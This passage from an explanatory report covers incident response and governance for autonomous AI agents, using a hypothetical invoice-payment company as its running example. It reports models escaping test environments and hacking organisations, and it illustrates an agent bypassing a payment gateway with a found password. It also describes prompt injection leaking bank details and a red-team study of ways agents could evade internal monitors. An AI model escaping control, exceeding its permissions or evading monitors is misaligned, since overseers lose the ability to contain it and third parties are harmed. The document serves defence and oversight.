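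Some changes are unannounced, such as when a provider substitutes another version of a model. An expiry date on the authorisation limits how long such a change can go unnoticed. It also forces the company to reassess regularly, as the NCSC recommends, whether the autonomy it has granted is still proportionate to the risk it will tolerate.

### The October 2026 practices

Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices grouped into five stages. The table lists the stages and adds how each might apply to the invoice company.

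| Stage | Practices | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond. | Send every payment through the gateway, and rehearse closing the bank queue |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate the monitors and keep them secure. | Raise an alert when the gateway refuses a payment, and send it a forbidden payment to test the alert |
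| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down the unwanted activity. | Save the logs and withdraw the agents' credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Find the gap, close it and test the repair |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell a supplier whose bank details have leaked |

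The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they apply especially to models that are not yet released or are running with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also suit companies that only use such agents. In its press release of 20 October, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation using the technology to adopt them.

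In the introduction to the first stage, NIST, NSA and CISA write that incidents involving agents raise considerations beyond established cybersecurity practice because of the agents' "nondeterministic nature and capacity for autonomous action". The first practice then lists ten measures, including giving agents only the access they need, running them on infrastructure that operators discard after one use, limiting them to approved network addresses, and testing the controls with both people and AI systems. None of the ten specifies how many times to repeat a test or how to interpret a clean result.

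One of the measures reduces the need for such numbers. The agencies advise designers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A designer who assumes this does not need to know whether an agent would exploit an open password file in 1% of runs or 10%, because the password must be removed either way. This approach works for faults that engineers can remove, but it does not help them decide how often the reading agent can be allowed to misread an amount.

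Johnson reports that the agencies also caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems for this, because there is too much data for researchers to read. People can still check a sample of the monitors' decisions, and fixed network limits can contain an agent when a monitor misses something.

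### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task's scope or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

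The agencies do not count prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because they treat the resulting action as instructed by the attacker. They treat a hidden trigger deliberately planted in a model the same way. They identify a control incident by its source, which is the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's server without instructions therefore causes both.

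It is useful to distinguish an injection from a bypass that nobody prompted because the two call for different repairs. After an injection, the company can look for the attacker, block the route and warn others about the method. If an agent bypassed a control without anyone prompting it to, there is no attacker to block, and the same model may do the same in other tasks or at other companies.

| Event in the invoice system | Likely classification |
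|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an invoice makes an agent email suppliers' bank details to a fraudster | Cybersecurity incident |
| The payment agent finds a password and, without instructions, uses it to pay an overdue invoice without going through the gateway | Control incident |
| The payment agent tries the same thing but fails because the password has expired | Near-miss |
| The reading agent records £1,900 instead of £1,600 | Probably neither, because the agent made an error within its task |

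When an event occurs, staff may not know which row it belongs in. The first two events can both look like an agent misusing its access, and running the task again may not reproduce either. To tell them apart, investigators need to see what the agent read before it acted. A company that leaves out the last row and counts only control incidents and near-misses could report an excellent record while its agents regularly misread invoices.

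NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That description would include prompt injection, because the user doesn't intend the actions an attacker induces, but would exclude an escape that did no damage outside the test environment. The definition in the practices is better for keeping records because it separates causes and includes failures that happened to be harmless.

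### People harmed by someone else's agent

An agent can harm a company that has never heard of it, as happened to the organisations hacked during the summer. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed.

The practices take victims into account. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and the eighth practice is to coordinate with those parties. The tenth, on sharing information publicly, could help people who do not yet know that an agent has affected them.

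Much of the criticism still holds. The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for the organisation that ran the agent, so they give the victim no right to be told. A reporting channel is also of little use to a company that sees strange activity on its server but does not know whose agent caused it and does not have the operator's logs, which would explain what happened.

Responsibility is unsettled in more ordinary cases as well. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists subjects for future work, including monitoring, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. If the payment agent's new model sends money to the wrong supplier, the model's developer, the firm that sold the agent and the invoice company may each hold some of the information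 needed to explain the error. The invoice company would be wise to specify in its contracts who must hand over which records, and how soon.

### Advice from the UK and Singapore

The NCSC's August post gives much of the same advice as the US practices, but it is for organisations that build or operate agents of any kind. Mascellino reports that it recommends threat modelling, sandboxes for higher-risk uses, network access that is closed by default, and credentials that expire quickly. Like the US agencies, the NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the controls around it, and it advises against relying only on safeguards built into the model. It also advises organisations to name the people responsible for an agent's operation and to give each agent its own identity. The post is interim advice, and the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

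An incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute covers a test in which agents had open access to the internet. According to *Cyber roundup*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW, the report identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage. ICAEW also says that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable.

That ranking is hard to apply to the invoice company. A capable agent may well find a gap in a barrier, and an alert member of staff might notice. But nobody stays vigilant through 5,000 approvals a month, so the company still needs the gateway to handle the routine cases. ICAEW's advice that training should suit each person's job is easier to follow. The finance staff would practise on a suspicious payment.

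Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

### What the law requires

Legal duties fall mostly on the developers of large models and on the providers of systems for sensitive uses. The table summarises the main duties.

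| Law | Who it applies to | Security | Incident reports | Outside audits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Systems must resist attack and perform consistently | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Only for some uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
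| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Developers must test models against attack and protect them | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No regular audit, but the European Commission can evaluate models | Enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased models | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None required | In force since January 2026 |
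| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Developers must publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours | None required | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Every year, starting in 2028 | In force from the start of 2027 |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the EU's high-risk duties. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, reports that New York has already opened registration for developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

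The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing variation between runs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. An agent that approves a job applicant in one run and rejects the same application in the next would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the article does not specify how many runs to test or what failure rate is acceptable, and it leaves measurement methods to later benchmarks. The state laws, which require published frameworks, incident reports and audits, do not set these figures either.

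The Act also requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The rule would apply to a provider that turned a scheduling agent into one that selects job applicants. It is less clear how the rule applies to an agent whose rented model changes every few months, and a provider could argue that it had planned for such replacements from the start.

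Legal definitions of an incident can be much narrower than the one in the October practices. California's "critical safety incident" covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A test agent that broke into another company's server and harmed nobody might not qualify, though it would plainly be a control incident. Companies that follow the practices would therefore report more than California requires, but only the law carries penalties for failing to report.

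NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. A developer that describes an escape at a conference has shared information but may still be required to file a report.

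None of the duties in the table apply to the invoice company, because it rents its models and uses them for a purpose outside the EU's high-risk list. Ordinary law still applies. If the company operates in the UK and an agent leaks the bank details of suppliers who are sole traders, data protection law may require it to notify the regulator within 72 hours, as it may for a leak with any other cause.

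Federal duties may eventually apply in the US. On 14 October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Cantwell and Rounds had urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing. This was only a request, and the October practices, published two days later, are voluntary.

### Outside assessment

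A company that writes, tests and approves its own assurance case has an interest in the result. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend partnering with independent auditors and evaluators, and two leading developers have recently given outsiders more access.

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic compares them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

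In mid-November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delay matters more for agents than for most products, because a report on one model may appear after the company has replaced it, too late for customers to avoid the risk.

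In an earlier test that relied on inside access, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitors. It also reports that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, when the test began. Someone who could only send prompts to the finished model could not have discovered this gap. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training for its most capable models.

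Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about investigating a break-in, while groups such as METR know more about how models behave, so a thorough assessment would need both. METR works at both companies, which is also a concern because a blind spot in its methods could affect the evidence about both.

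### Records an assessor needs

To check a claimed failure rate, an assessor needs the records of every trial, including those the company stopped or discarded. Without the full list, the assessor could not tell if staff had run 400 trials and kept the best 299. Each record should give the versions of the models, prompts and tools, the permissions in force, and the rule or judge that decided whether the run had failed.

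To investigate one payment, the assessor would want different records: the complete recording that engineers use for replay, and the gateway's record of who delegated the task, who approved the payment and which policy applied. Together these should show whether the agent followed a hidden instruction or acted on its own. Saul also recommends listing every account and key an agent uses, mapping where its data goes, and describing how it fails, including how a compromise could pass for normal behaviour.

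The assessor should choose at random which live runs to examine, because results from runs the company picks can't be generalised to other runs. If 60 randomly chosen runs contain no failures, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%.

Organisations also have to keep logs long enough to investigate problems they discover late. The EU AI Act will generally require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That would be too short for the invoice company if it discovered a January overpayment only in its year-end accounts. It could keep the payment records for several years and delete the full text of routine runs sooner, provided staff can suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.
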